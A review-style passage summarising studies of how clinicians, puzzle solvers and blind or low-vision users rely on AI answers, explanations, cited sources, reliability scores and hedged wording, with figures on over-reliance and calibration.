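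### Other studies of clinicians

Sources can persuade readers much as details do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered text questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system helped them correct 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

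When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did. This is only an association, based on 48 decisions. The researchers did not assign the apparent support at random, and doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a source.

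An explanation can also help an expert check individual findings but not the conclusion drawn from them. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about an AI system that determines how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but gave them too little information about why the system had chosen the overall stage. A radiologist could therefore confirm every lesion and still miss an error in the overall stage.

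Other studies have found that clinicians follow bad advice. Radiographers and students in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tended to adopt the AI's diagnosis, which sometimes made them less accurate. Even so, a poorly performing system could still improve their accuracy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which biased AI advice with explanations lowered 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognize the bias, but the figure does not show that they would have done better without them.

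*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is a wider review with more favorable results. It reports that AI with explanations improved diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 studies that measured it, and raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. These results are consistent with the failures described above, because average accuracy can rise even when explanations make some wrong suggestions more convincing.

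### When written explanations do help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation depends on the task. In their first experiment, 27 people tried to identify the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation or heat map left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

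The researchers then gave different kinds of help to separate groups of 20 people. In both tasks, the AI was right 60% of the time.

| Task | Help provided with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic problems in text | None | 62.5% | 27.5% |
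| Logic problems in text | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic problems in text | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw written explanations corrected fewer than half as many of the AI's mistakes as people who saw probabilities. This difference could be due to chance, because recovery rates across the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models.

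On the logic problems, written explanations raised overall accuracy from 48.5% with the AI's answer alone to 72.5%. This may be because readers can check a written argument against the words of a logic problem, whereas to check an explanation of a visual pattern they have to match each sentence to shapes in the picture. A chatbot's account of a photograph is more like the visual puzzle, though photographs also contain features that are easy to name and check.

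### Readers who cannot see the image

Blind and low-vision people often use vision-language models to describe images, and they may have no quick way to check the details. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind or low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in such descriptions. When participants had only one description, they flagged 24 claims in total, most often because detail was missing (13 claims) or the wording was tentative (5). If people treat a lack of detail as a sign of unreliability, a detailed description may seem reliable even when it is wrong.

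The researchers also summarized where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed. With these summaries, participants flagged an average of 2.62 claims per image, 4.9 times as many as with a single description. The share of flagged claims that were false alarms fell from 21% (5 of 24) to 11% (13 of 118). The increase in flagged claims probably overstates how much better participants became at finding errors, since nine descriptions contain more errors than one.

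#### Scoring the details and the inference

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested scores that warn readers about weak explanations. One score, visual fidelity, is the share of an explanation's visual details that a second model confirms in the image. The other, contrastiveness, measures how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer compared with the alternatives:

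contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the answers

In one example, a model labeled a photograph as taken at noon when it was taken in the afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building but not the time on it. A separate model rated how strongly the explanation supported each option, giving "noon" 0.98, "afternoon" 0.72 and the others almost nothing. Contrastiveness was therefore about 0.98 / 1.72, or 0.57. Visual fidelity was 0.50, so the product of the two scores was about 0.29, a strong warning that the answer might be wrong.

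Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was right. Each version of the test had 30 participants per dataset. On questions about everyday scenes, showing the product of the scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. It reduced trust in wrong answers by 15.4 points and doubt about right ones by 5.3. These results exclude "unsure" responses.

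Checking both the details and the inference worked much better than checking just one. Either score alone reduced mistaken trust by only about 2 to 4 points. Changing the score's label to "AI confidence" made little difference to how people responded. Scores with lower calibration error generally led to better decisions.

### What hedging gains and costs

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted answers worded with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. The researchers varied the wording regardless of whether the answer was right, so a hedge could lower trust in a right answer as easily as in a wrong one.

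To estimate the effect of better hedging, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers told right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The method also requires the model's internal confidence to be informative. Hedges based on a stated confidence that barely varied would be much less useful.

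Explaining an AI's uncertainty may add little to the effect of stating it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about 0.25 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty did not significantly change their confidence.

#### Stating the chance of being wrong

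An earlier experiment suggests that careful wording can limit the harm. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) began with observations of six blind people using automatic captions on Twitter. One caption began "I am not really confident" and described a man on a skateboard, but the photograph showed Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage. A participant said she would probably have shared the picture as a photo of a skateboarder. Others made up explanations to connect wrong captions with the text of the post.

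The researchers then tested different wordings with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Some captions emphasized the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), others the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). The second wording lowered trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale for captions that did not fit the post, but did not significantly change trust in captions that did.

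However, a caption can fit the post and still be wrong. One that fitted a wildlife post described a swimming bear, but the picture showed two otters. The wording therefore made people more skeptical of captions that already sounded odd. It might not help them catch a plausible mistake, such as naming the wrong city for a street scene with Portuguese signs.

#### Hedging right answers

The better a system can identify its own mistakes, the fewer right answers it has to withhold to avoid them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a language model with an error rate of 25% would have to withhold over half of its right answers to reduce that rate to 5%. Out of 100 answers, it would withhold at least 38 right ones to remove about 23 wrong ones. If it hedged those answers instead, readers could still use them, but about three in five of the hedges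 would be on right answers.
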